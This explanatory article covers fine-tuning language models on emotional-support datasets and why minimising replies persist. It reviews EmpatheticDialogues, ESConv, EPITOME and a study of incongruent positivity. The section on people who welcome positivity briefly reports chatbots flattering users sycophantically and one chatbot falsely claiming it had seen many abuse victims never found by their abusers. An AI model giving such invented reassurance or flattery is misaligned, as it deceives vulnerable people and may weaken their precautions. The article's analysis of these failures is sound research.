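# Fine-tuning language models on emotional data, and why it does not by itself make their replies supportive

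## How models are trained on emotional conversations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people now describe their troubles to these programs, and researchers have tried to make the replies more supportive by fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on a chosen set of examples. They mostly use emotional data, meaning conversations whose replies or situations are labeled for emotion, empathy or support strategy. The person who describes a trouble is the seeker, and the person or model who replies is the supporter.

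Suppose someone seeking support writes, "I am burned out at school and can't study anymore." One supporter answers, "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily." Another says that this sounds exhausting and asks whether anything in particular makes it worse. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) gives the post and the first answer as an example of minimising, which is playing down a problem with generic or oversimplified reassurance or advice. The second answer follows the pattern of one that the paper labels as not minimising. Both supporters mean well, but the first gives advice that would suit almost any complaint instead of trying to find out what is wrong.

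Almajed and ALdayel tested whether training on emotional data makes a model write fewer answers like the first. Minimising language persisted after the training, although one would expect it to decrease. The remaining questions are why it persisted and what a method would have to teach besides emotional wording.

How chatbots reply to distress matters more as more people turn to them for support. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Young people do so more often. In a RAND survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Shares are higher in surveys that count only people who already use generative AI. In a study summarised by Gawel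 in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), nearly a third of adult users had sought mental health support from AI, as had almost half of the users in severe psychological distress.

### The stages of training

A chat model goes through several rounds of training before anyone fine-tunes it on emotional conversations. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a post about burnout with an answer or with more posts about burnout.

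Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer requests. Developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Most then train it on human judgements of quality, using preference training, reinforcement learning or both. Preference training takes pairs of replies to the same message and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. A person, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

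Fine-tuning a model on emotional data takes far less computation than pretraining it. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) describe a model with 85 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. They pretrained it on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, using 32 graphics processors for two days. Fine-tuning it on about 22,300 examples from emotional conversations took one more hour on a single processor. Pretraining therefore used roughly 1,500 times as much processor time as fine-tuning.

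Experiments also start from different kinds of models. Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two open models. Meta had already instruction-tuned the first, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion weights, so it already had a settled way of answering people. The second, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has about 7 billion weights and was pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so the emotional examples also had to teach it to reply.

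### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

The usual way to train on emotional conversations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. It minimises this quantity, called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the supporter's turn, and $y$ is the supporter's actual reply in the data. The reply's token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the reply's tokens before it. The model assigns probability $p$ to $y_t$, given everything that precedes it. The sum $\sum_t$ adds the logarithms over all positions in the reply, and the minus sign makes the total positive, because the logarithm of a number below one is negative. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a token it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

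Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, write the same aim as a product, the probability of the whole reply being the probabilities of its tokens multiplied together. Taking the negative logarithm turns their product into the sum above. Their procedure is typical:

1. They cut each conversation into pieces of five messages, four of context and then one reply by the supporter.
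2. The model computes a probability for every token of that reply, each time with the real preceding tokens in view and never its own guesses.
3. An algorithm works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly that way.
4. After five passes through the data, they keep the version with the lowest perplexity on conversations held back from training.

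Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The formula accounts for the seeker's feelings only through the words in $x$. If the supporter in the data wrote "Everyone goes through this", training makes those words more probable after a post about burnout, just as it would for a better reply. Because probabilities sum to one, the other replies become less probable in total, but the loss contains no information about which of them would hurt. The model also writes no replies of its own during SFT, so there are none to judge.

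The labels in emotional data affect the loss only if researchers build them into training. Liu and colleagues did this in some of their models by placing a special token before each reply to name the support strategy, so that the model predicts the strategy first and then the words given that strategy. Almajed and ALdayel sorted Reddit replies from EPITOME, a dataset with grades for expressed empathy, by the strength of the emotional reaction, and trained separate models on replies with weak and strong reactions.

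Much fine-tuning of open models now uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. LoRA reduces the memory and computation needed for fine-tuning but does not change the loss function.

### EmpatheticDialogues: a word for the situation

Two datasets from before ChatGPT shaped this line of work, and their labels apply to different things. One is EmpatheticDialogues, which Rashkin and colleagues built and presented in 2019. It contains 24,850 short conversations among 810 US crowdworkers. In each conversation, one worker chose an emotion word from a few drawn from a list of 32, wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. The conversations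 average 4.3 messages.

In one conversation labeled "afraid", the seeker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night. The listener replies, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The label describes the seeker's situation, not the quality of the reply, and the replies vary. In another conversation, labeled "terrified", the seeker's brother jumped out from hiding, and the listener answers, "lol is he younger or older?" That is a fair response to a prank, but the same label also covers situations in which it would be a terrible one.

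Fine-tuning on these conversations helped the small models of the time. For the 85-million-weight model, perplexity on held-out replies fell from 28.0 to 21.2. Crowdworkers rated how well the replies showed understanding of the seeker's feelings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.31 to 3.25. Replies by human listeners scored 4.19.

Rashkin and colleagues then used a classifier to guess the seeker's emotion and put the guessed word in front of the text given to the model. The rating did not improve (3.16, a difference within the margin of error). In a different system, which picks an existing reply from a list instead of writing one, adding the guessed emotion raised the rating from 3.71 to 3.93, but adding a guessed topic raised it to 4.03, so the improvement apparently did not come from knowing the emotion in particular. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the writing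 model, given a topic word, replied "I'm glad to hear that" to a seeker who had said that someone came to the door with a gun.

### ESConv: a strategy for each turn

Liu and colleagues thought that empathy was only one part of support, and that untrained people are not reliably good at the rest. So for their dataset, ESConv, they required supporters to take a tutorial and pass an exam, which 425 of 5,449 applicants did. The tutorial taught them to explore the problem, comfort the person seeking help, and then move towards action, three stages adapted from a textbook theory of helping. Before writing each message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies, such as a question, a reflection of the seeker's feelings, affirmation and reassurance, or a suggestion, and that strategy became the message's label.

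The original dataset has 1,053 conversations with 31,410 messages, or about 30 per conversation. In the paper's worked example, a student whose school closed without warning in the pandemic rates their anxiety at 5 out of 5 at the start and 2 at the end. The supporter first asks why the student feels frustrated (labelled as a question), then calls the news "really upsetting and stressful" (affirmation and reassurance) and says they would have felt the same (self-disclosure). Only later does the supporter suggest talking to parents or a close friend.

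Across the dataset, seekers' average rating of their emotional intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Part of that fall comes from selection, because Liu and colleagues used improvement in the seeker's rating as one criterion for keeping a conversation. Still, the dataset records how seekers felt before and after, which EmpatheticDialogues does not.

A model under SFT will tend to copy the mix of strategies in its training data. Reassurance makes up 16.1% of supporter messages, suggestions 15.6%, and reflection of feelings 7.8%, so about four messages reassure or advise for every one that puts the seeker's feeling into words. The phrases most typical of the reassuring messages include "you will" and "through this". Such a phrase may be just what the seeker needs in a long conversation, after several questions. But the training pieces hold only four messages of context, so the model is often trained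 on the reassurance without the earlier questions that made it appropriate.

Researchers still use ESConv, whose current public release has 1,300 conversations. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional support systems, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) finds two or more strategies in 17.7% of the supporters' turns, so one label per turn is often not enough. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which uses the dataset as its public sample of human support, points out that the supporters were trained peers. Professional counsellors would avoid some of what these peers do, such as talking about their own experiences.

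Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million weights, on ESConv with the strategy tokens, and had crowdworkers talk to it and to the original. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's support 73 times and the original's 20 times, and the rest were ties. The margin was narrower, 51 to 34, against a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without strategy labels. Fine-tuning improved this model, and the labels seem to have helped further.

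The paper includes one full pair of conversations, in which a seeker is worn down by a friend's drinking. The original BlenderBot soon starts talking about its own life, until the seeker asks whether it is there to help. The fine-tuned version improves on this by asking where the friend drinks and acknowledging that the seeker is exhausted. But the original told the seeker "I am sure you will get through it", and the fine-tuned version, after reflecting the seeker's feelings, added "but I think you can get through this!" A model can therefore learn the techniques of a trained supporter and still offer the old reassurance in nearly the same words, though one pair of conversations is not enough to tell how often this happens.

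## Positivity that does not fit: minimising, dismissive and unrealistic replies

Telling people that they will get through something is sometimes appropriate. Almajed and ALdayel call a positive reply incongruent when it does not match what the person seeking support needs at that moment, and they assume that a distressed person mostly needs acknowledgement. They sort incongruent replies under three labels.

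The burnout reply about drinking more water is minimising. A dismissive reply overlooks the seeker's problem or implies that they are overreacting. In one example, someone overwhelmed by homework is told, "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." An unrealistic reply promises outcomes or offers solutions detached from the seeker's situation, such as telling a person who has failed a test three times that with more self-belief "everything will magically work out". A reply can have several of these labels, and it is labelled "none" if none of them applies.

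The examples are clearer than the definitions. The homework reply could count as minimising as well as dismissive, because taking a deep breath is also generic advice. The definition of minimising also combines playing down a feeling with giving simple advice, though each can occur without the other. Someone facing eviction may need simple advice such as "Go to the housing office before Friday."

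### Toxic positivity, reframing and sycophancy

Toxic positivity is a more familiar term than incongruent positivity. As Almajed and ALdayel describe the psychological literature, toxic positivity means a broad norm of staying positive in every situation, or a way of coping that can lead people to deny what they feel. A person can practise it alone, whereas incongruent positivity is a fault in one reply to one person, which even someone without that habit can give. Incongruent positivity is the more useful idea for studying language models because annotators can judge whether a reply fits without deciding whether a program has a coping style.

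Positive reframing means describing the same trouble from a more hopeful angle. Almajed and ALdayel labelled four strategies that Ziems and colleagues had defined in 2022: growth (presenting the trouble as a chance to develop), impermanence (assuring the person that it will pass), optimism (drawing attention to what is going well) and thankfulness (encouraging gratitude). Almajed and ALdayel added a fifth, relatability, in which the supporter shares a similar experience. These strategies are not faults in themselves, but any of them can go wrong.

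Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is often the opposite of minimising. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who regularly turn to chatbots for emotional support. Some of the chats it collected contain openings such as "You've hit the nail on the head" and "You're absolutely right". A minimising reply tends to contradict the seeker, who thinks the trouble is serious. If someone writes that an unanswered message proves their partner is cheating, a sycophantic reply agrees, while a minimising one says that everyone gets busy. A model trained only to stop flattering people could therefore still minimise their problems.

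### The same words to different people

On the night before an exam, "this will pass" may be all a student needs to hear after a word about how nerve-racking exams are. The exam will be over the next day. A woman whose husband has just died will still have lost him after the worst of her grief has eased. Telling her "this will pass" treats the loss as temporary, and she may hear it as a request to grieve less. *Consoling the Bereaved*, a study of sympathy cards, cites earlier research in which 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice and the minimising of their feelings as generally unhelpful. They valued presence, a willingness to listen and expressions of care.

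Whether "this will pass" is minimising depends on the seeker's situation, so nobody could label it correctly from the wording alone.

Normalising, or telling people that others feel as they do, is harder still. Almajed and ALdayel's example of minimising begins "Everyone goes through this", yet *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice from language models, counts normalisation as part of empathy when it presents the patient's emotion as understandable and legitimate. These judgements are compatible because they concern different kinds of sentence. "Everyone goes through this" is about how common the trouble is, and people easily hear a common trouble as a small one. A reply like "Anyone would be exhausted after a term like that" instead ties the feeling to something that happened to this student.

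People also differ in how they react to learning that they are not alone. *Self-esteem in new light* reports "Everyone feels bad sometimes" as a theme from interviews with adolescents after online therapy for low self-esteem, grouped under the heading "Unique but not alone". In *A qualitative exploration of the psychosocial needs of people* with long-term conditions, one participant felt "a little bit better" after discovering others with the same problems. Others felt worse when they met people with similar symptoms, so they avoided peer support.

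Some seekers ask outright for encouragement. Someone who writes "My driving test is in an hour, tell me I can do it" wants to hear that they can, not to explore what makes driving tests stressful. The annotation scheme's model answer, which validates the worry and invites further discussion, would not fit here.

A request for encouragement still does not excuse a false promise. *An integrative review of the use of the concept of reassurance* in clinical practice lists both words of encouragement and clear, honest feedback as ways of reassuring patients, but treats deceptive encouragement as false reassurance. A supporter can remind the learner driver of months of practice without guaranteeing a pass. In one of the chats that Volpato and colleagues collected, the chatbot gives false reassurance about a much more serious matter. A participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and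 was afraid that the relative would find them. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation, "none of which have been found or harassed by their abusers". It had no such experience, and a person who believed it might take fewer precautions.

### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists studied unhelpful support long before chatbots. The Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory, developed by Ingram and colleagues, lists 24 unhelpful responses. People recall a stressful time and rate how much of each response they got from others, on a scale of 0 (none) to 4 (a lot). The items fall into four groups: distancing (withdrawing from the person), bumbling (awkwardness), minimising and blaming.

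The inventory uses "minimising" slightly differently from Almajed and ALdayel. *The moderating role of an oxytocin receptor gene polymorphism*, a study of unsupportive parents and peers, illustrates the minimising group with the item "Would feel that I was overreacting", which Almajed and ALdayel would call dismissive. The oxytocin study places the item closest to incongruent positivity, "Would try to cheer me up when I was not ready to", under bumbling, while *Early life adverse experiences and loneliness among young adults* places it under minimising. In the oxytocin study, people who reported one kind of unhelpful response also tended to report the others, with correlations between the four scores ranging from 0.42 to 0.65, and the researchers used the total score.

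The words "when I was not ready to" also depend on something only the recipient knows. *Dysfunctional Social Support*, a study of support at work, distinguishes two ways of measuring unhelpful help. Researchers can ask recipients how they reacted, which measures the harm directly, or what the other person did, which tells supporters more about what to avoid. Almajed and ALdayel's annotators, by contrast, had to guess from a post how its writer would take each reply.

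Research on comforting shows more clearly what a good reply contains. Much of it follows the communication scholar Brant Burleson, who ranked messages by person-centredness. *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* defines this as how far a message explicitly acknowledges the other person's feelings and helps them reappraise the situation. Advice alone ranks low. According to *Consoling the Bereaved*, compliments, memories and religious or philosophical statements in sympathy cards rank in the middle, while expressions of care, presence and identification with the bereaved person's feelings rank high.

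Reappraisal is part of that definition, so a supporter can offer a more hopeful view and still be person-centred. *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people's emotional distress* reports that Burleson wanted comforting both to help people feel better now and to leave them better able to cope later. A reply that only agrees that everything is awful may not help them cope later. The water-and-walking reply lacks any sign that its writer has taken in the feeling it is meant to change.

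Experiments have linked person-centred messages to emotional improvement. *Say you'll be there*, a study of friendships between young adults, notes that in many of these experiments, participants told their troubles to research assistants trained to respond in a set style. So less is known about which remarks help in conversations between friends, where each person adjusts to the other.

People sometimes play down their own troubles too. Herderich describes an experiment by McRae and colleagues in which people tried to change how they felt about emotional pictures. Some played down how bad the situation was, and others imagined that it would improve, took a more distant view or reminded themselves of what they could do. The last two strategies lowered their arousal. People who choose such a thought for themselves already know what they feel, but a supporter who suggests it has yet to show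 that they understand those feelings.

The most direct evidence that cheering people up can fail comes from six experiments with young adults by Denise Marigold, a social psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and her co-authors. Some experiments used imagined events, such as a break-up or a bad grade, and others involved real friends. According to Pacific Standard's *Your Gloomy Friends Don't Want Cheering Up*, the team compared positive reframing with what they called negative validation, which means telling people that their situation is hard and that their feelings are normal and appropriate to it. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of reframing and "that really sucks" as one of validation.

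People with low self-esteem found cheerful support far less helpful. The University of Waterloo's *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* reports that the researchers found no evidence that it helped them at all, and that the friends who tried it often felt worse about themselves afterwards. Participants in the supporting role said they understood that pessimists would not respond well to positivity, but many offered it anyway.

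The experiments do not show that all hopeful replies are unwelcome. Marigold's team defined positive reframing broadly, to include assurances that the event will help the person grow, that things will very likely improve and that the problem is minor. Calling the problem minor is plainly minimising, but a reply could offer the other two assurances without doing so. The effect also concerned people with low self-esteem, and even they can accept kind words in some conditions. In *More Than Words*, Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007) varied how abstractly people described a recent compliment from their partner. With the right prompting, people with low self-esteem felt as good about the compliment as others did. A chatbot usually has no information about a new user's self-esteem, so it has to find out how the person responds to encouragement or start with something that works for most people.

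### People who welcome the positivity

Many regular users like how positive chatbots are. The 24 participants in *Generative Confidants* used products such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, they wrote 92 diary entries about these conversations. Twenty-two participants reported that difficult feelings gave way to better ones during or after a chat. One praised the chatbot as "much more positive than anyone else in my life".

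The chats show what they were responding to. In the transcripts that 22 people shared, chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 of them and told 15 that their feelings were normal or understandable. One participant had handed in a research proposal during a run of misfortunes, and a chatbot told them that submitting it at all was "monumental". In the same message, it acknowledged that they were unhappy with the proposal and told them they could "feel gutted". The message is extravagant, but it refers to what this person did and how they felt about it, whereas the water-and-walking reply does neither.

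The chatbots seldom offered encouragement alone. They reflected feelings back to 14 participants and asked personal questions of 16, and in 42 of the 75 chats a question came within the chatbot's first three messages. We therefore cannot tell from the diaries how people would have taken the encouragement without the questions. The participants had also chosen to keep using chatbots in this way, so people put off by the cheerfulness were unlikely to be in the study. Volpato and colleagues also excluded people taking medication for their mental health. Participants who liked the replies could still worry about them, and 12 of the 24 raised concerns such as sycophancy and dependence. One said of the chatbot that "it wants to tell you what like you want to hear".

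Still, the diaries show that training a model to avoid all positivity would be a mistake, because it would remove the encouragement that many users come for.

### What annotators found in 745 conversations

To find out how common misguided positivity is among people and models, Almajed and ALdayel collected 745 Reddit posts and classified their severity by forum. They labelled the 366 posts from r/advice and r/situationshipsadvice as mild concerns and the 379 from r/stress and r/grief as severe concerns. They acknowledge that this division is rough. A complaint about homework in r/stress is classified as more severe than a collapsing marriage in r/advice.

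Each post came with one human reply, which in the stress and grief forums was the highest-ranked comment. The researchers also generated a reply to each post with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. This model has about one billion weights, making it smaller than the two they later fine-tuned and far smaller than the chatbots in the diary study. Two trained annotators labelled each reply without being told whether a person or the model had written it, and a third person reviewed the quality of the labels.

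The percentages below come from the paper's bar chart. They are apparently shares of all the labels given, because each column adds up to 100, apart from rounding, even though a reply could have several labels.

| Label | People, mild | Llama 3.2 1B, mild | People, severe | Llama 3.2 1B, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
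| Unrealistic | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| None of these | 11.2% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 51.0% |

The paper's text gives different figures from its chart. In the text, Almajed and ALdayel report that 76.1% of human replies to severe concerns and 64.2% of those to mild ones were labelled "none", meaning they contained no misguided positivity. For the model, they report 20.0% for severe concerns and 51.0% for mild ones. Those figures cannot be right. A reply labelled "none" cannot also be minimising, yet 56.8% of human replies to mild concerns were minimising, which together with the 64.2% makes 121%. The paper's appendix, like the chart, puts the human "none" share for severe concerns at 64.16%. The significance tests are also consistent with the chart. For human replies, the test of "none" between mild and severe concerns gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, far lower than a difference between 64.2%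 and 76.1% would produce in samples of this size. The 20.0% reported for the model's replies to severe concerns is actually the share of human replies to mild concerns that were unrealistic.

The correction changes the results considerably. According to the text, people avoid misguided positivity better than the model for all concerns, and by 56 percentage points for severe ones. In the chart, the model does far better than people on mild concerns, and people lead by 13 points on severe ones. The text also describes the model's replies as more unrealistic than people's, but the model's replies were rarely labelled unrealistic in any setting, while people's advice often was.

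The claim that the model responded to grief and stress less well than people did still holds, but in a weaker form. Its replies were dismissive about twice as often as human replies. The difference in minimising, 33.0% against 26.8%, is less certain. If there were no real difference, samples of this size would still show a gap that large about 6% of the time. The comparison was also demanding, because the human replies to severe concerns were the ones readers had voted to the top.

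How far to trust any of the labels depends on whether two people would assign the same ones. Almajed and ALdayel measured this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For misguided positivity, it averaged 0.88 for mild concerns and 0.31 for severe ones. If each annotator applied the label to half the replies, they would agree on 94% of all replies at a kappa of 0.88 and about 66% at a kappa of 0.31.

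Almajed and ALdayel attribute the low figure to real ambiguity in judging replies to great distress, rather than to careless work. The hard cases make that plausible, especially since the severe group includes both exam nerves and bereavement. But ambiguity does not make the percentages more reliable. Random disagreement mostly obscures real differences, while two annotators with different standards would produce different percentages, and the published average would reflect neither annotator's judgement. The conclusions about severe concerns, where a misjudged reply can do the most harm, therefore rest on the less reliable labels.

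The reframing labels show that a hopeful message and a minimising one are different things. Over half of the model's reframing labels for mild concerns were impermanence, the assurance that the trouble will pass. Since 76.1% of its labels there were "none", at least three in ten of these replies must have told the seeker that things would get better without any annotator objecting. With severe concerns the model almost never said so. Impermanence fell to about 1% of its labels, and nearly four-fifths of its replies used no reframing at all, yet almost half were still minimising, dismissive or unrealistic. It could brush off grieving or stressed people without a silver lining in sight. (In their discussion, Almajed and ALdayel write that models relied heavily on impermanence for both kinds of concern, which their own chart contradicts.)

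When people answered severe concerns, about a third of the reframing labels on their replies were relatability, compared with well under 1% of those on the model's. Someone who has lost a parent can tell another mourner so, but a model that learned to copy such replies would have to invent a loss.

The annotators also chose which of the two replies to each post gave more emotional relief. For mild concerns, they chose the model's reply 65.8% of the time and the human one 1.6%. They judged the replies equal in 11.2% of cases and found relief in neither in 21.3%. For severe concerns, they preferred the human reply by 50.1% to 33.8%, with 6.3% equal and 9.8% neither. These figures are mixed up in the paper's text, which gives the model's share for severe concerns as 1.6%. As with the labels, the numbers add up to 100 only in the arrangement given here, which also fits the significance tests.

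The model's lead on mild concerns is partly due to how the question defined relief. Almajed and ALdayel defined it as emotional support or reassurance "rather than generic or solution-focused advice", but people who post in r/advice have asked for advice. A blunt "don't text him" may be the best reply to a post and would still lose under this definition. It could also be labelled minimising, because that label covers oversimplified advice, so some of the 56.8% may be replies that the seekers were glad to get.

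## What the labels in emotional data record

Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned their two models on replies from EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Almajed and ALdayel labelled different replies for misguided positivity. EPITOME's grades record how openly a supporter expresses empathy, but not whether the reply downplays the problem.

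### How EPITOME grades a reply

Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales designed for face-to-face therapy to short written exchanges online. They separated three ways of expressing empathy. In an emotional reaction, the supporter expresses warmth, compassion or concern. In an interpretation, the supporter communicates an understanding of what the seeker feels or is going through. In an exploration, the supporter asks about something the seeker has not mentioned. Annotators grade each of the three separately, as 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The paper's examples are all replies to the same post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

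| | Grade 1 (weak) | Grade 2 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A supporter can also earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience of their own. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", gets 0 on all three scales, as do bare facts and insults.

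In EPITOME, annotators judge whether a reply expresses or alludes to feelings such as warmth and concern. A hint of such a feeling gets a 1 and an explicit mention gets a 2, so the grade measures how explicit the feeling is, not how intense it is or whether the seeker would welcome it. By this rule, "I feel a little sorry for you" should get a 2. EPITOME also includes "Everything will be fine" as an example of empathy. People who write this usually mean it kindly, but it is generic reassurance and could easily be minimising to someone on the edge of an anxiety attack.

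A minimising sentence also cannot lower the grade. In a small trial, Sharma and colleagues gave three computer science students some low-scoring replies and automatic feedback on how to improve them. The students raised the average total from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One seeker complained of being blamed for everything on a day that kept getting worse, and the original reply was "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start." The new version was "I'm sorry that today sucks, but tomorrow is a fresh start." This is better because it recognises the bad day first, but it keeps the line about tomorrow, which the seeker may still hear as a request to stop complaining. Minimising replies do score lower on other scales. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a language model scores empathy from 1 to 5, and the lowest score is for replies that ignore the emotion or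 are "blunt, detached, or invalidating".

The emotional-reaction grade also depends very little on the seeker's situation. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the grades, then trained it again without the seeker's posts. On the Reddit replies, it predicted 79.4% of emotional-reaction grades correctly with the posts and 79.2% without them. Guessing 0 every time would have been right for 67%. A second measure, which gives the rarer grades more weight, fell by three points without the posts, so they helped somewhat. Still, the grade is close to being a surface feature, a property that can be judged from the reply's wording alone. Judging whether "this will pass" is minimising requires knowing the seeker's situation as well.

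### What the "strong" and "weak" sets contain

Eight crowdworkers graded 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, after training by phone and feedback on practice posts. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.69. Of the pairs, 3,081 came from 55 mental health forums on Reddit, and the rest from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Only the Reddit pairs are public, and their grades are as follows.

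| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2,034 | 899 | 148 |
| Interpretations | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 |
| Explorations | 2,600 | 104 | 377 |

Almajed and ALdayel made two training sets of 1,047 pairs each from the emotional-reaction grades. Their "weak emotion" set has replies with grade 0, and their "strong emotion" set has replies with grades 1 and 2. In the table, 899 replies have grade 1 and 148 have grade 2, which adds up to 1,047, so the strong set is almost certainly every public reply with any emotional reaction. If so, 86% of its replies were originally graded "weak" and only hint at a feeling, even though Almajed and ALdayel describe the set as "moderate to intense affective expression". The other 148 name a feeling.

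This does not mean that 86% of the strong set is minimising. "I'm here for you", for example, hints at concern without naming it, but it doesn't promise anything or play down the problem. Sharma and colleagues mention replies that briefly express a feeling and then give a lot of instructions, such as "Sorry to hear that! Try doing ...". These are harder to classify, because whether they are minimising depends on the instructions and on the post they answer.

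Neither paper counts how many of the 899 replies are minimising, but someone could count them using the code repository, *Empathy in Text-based Mental Health Support* (2020). It holds the text of every Reddit post and reply, each reply's grade, and the words the annotators based that grade on. Labelling a few hundred grade-1 replies for minimising would take only days, and the result would make the fine-tuning experiment much easier to interpret.

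The weak set's name is also misleading, because its replies contain no emotional reaction but may still show a good deal of understanding. "This must be terrifying" gets a 2 for interpretation but presumably a 0 for emotional reaction, since it doesn't mention the supporter's own feelings. That would put it in the weak set, which also includes advice and insults.

*The uncivil empathy* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2023) lets us estimate how common such replies are. It reports at least one of the three forms of empathy in 2,381 of the 3,081 Reddit replies, which leaves 700 with none. Those 700 are among the 2,034 replies with no emotional reaction, so the other 1,334 (66%) must contain an interpretation or an exploration. Almajed and ALdayel do not explain how they chose 1,047 of the 2,034 for their weak set. If they chose at random, about 690 of the 1,047 communicate understanding or ask a question.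 Even if they took all 700 replies without empathy, the remaining 347 would still do so.

The strong set cannot reach 66%. Chen and colleagues counted 1,458 replies with interpretations and 480 with explorations, so at most 1,938 replies have one or the other. Of these, 1,334 have no emotional reaction, which leaves at most 604 for the strong set, or 58% of it. These figures are approximate because their count of interpretations is 22 higher than the original paper's. Unless the selection of weak replies was skewed, the "weak" set has more replies that show understanding or ask a question than the "strong" set.

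Some of the replies labeled as understanding show little of it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three communication experts regrade 50 EPITOME conversations. The experts found strong interpretations in 20% of the conversations, while the crowdworkers had found them in 50%. The two groups agreed much better on emotional reactions, with a kappa of 0.70, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. The split between the two training sets is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much understanding each contains.

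Sharing a similar experience can also earn a reply a high grade without helping the seeker. Chen and colleagues quote a reply that they labelled empathetic but not helpful. The seeker was overwhelmed because a bad spell had returned after a good month, and the supporter answered that they felt just as bad every day and wanted to "fade away". Chen and colleagues examined 50 replies that had high empathy grades but that moderation software had flagged as toxic or harmful, and judged only 26% of them helpful. Only one person judged the replies, and the sample was chosen to be difficult, so the figure is weak evidence about EPITOME as a whole. But SFT trains a model on the whole reply, including the parts that had nothing to do with its grade.

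### Emotional and cognitive empathy

Psychologists distinguish emotional empathy, which is responding with feeling to what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, which is working out what they feel and why. In EPITOME, emotional reactions are a form of emotional empathy, and interpretations and explorations are forms of cognitive empathy. A supporter can express either without the other. They could write "I feel really sad for you" in reply to almost any sad post, even one they had only skimmed, but a supporter who writes "This must be terrifying" must have noticed that the seeker is afraid.

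Almajed and ALdayel sorted their training data by emotional empathy only. But they think a distressed person needs acknowledgement, which in EPITOME's terms is closer to an interpretation than to an emotional reaction. In their model answer, the supporter acknowledges the seeker's stress and asks what is making it worse, without mentioning their own feelings. This looks like an interpretation followed by an exploration, so a similar reply could well have ended up in the weak set.

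Sharma and colleagues objected that research on language processing concentrated on warmth and compassion, although mental health support values communicated understanding more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models do well on tests of cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) but show weaker affective (emotional) empathy than people do, though it calls this picture tentative. If it is right, training on emotional reactions targets the kind of empathy models are weaker at. The kind they are better at may still not appear in their replies, since a model can correctly identify a seeker's fear in a test and still answer that everything will be fine.

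### Expressed and perceived empathy

EPITOME's annotators judged expressed empathy, the empathy that a reader can find in the supporter's words. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may differ from perceived empathy, which is how much the seeker feels understood and cared for. They chose expressed empathy because asking distressed people to rate the replies they receive is difficult and ethically risky, and because psychotherapy research links expressed empathy to good outcomes.

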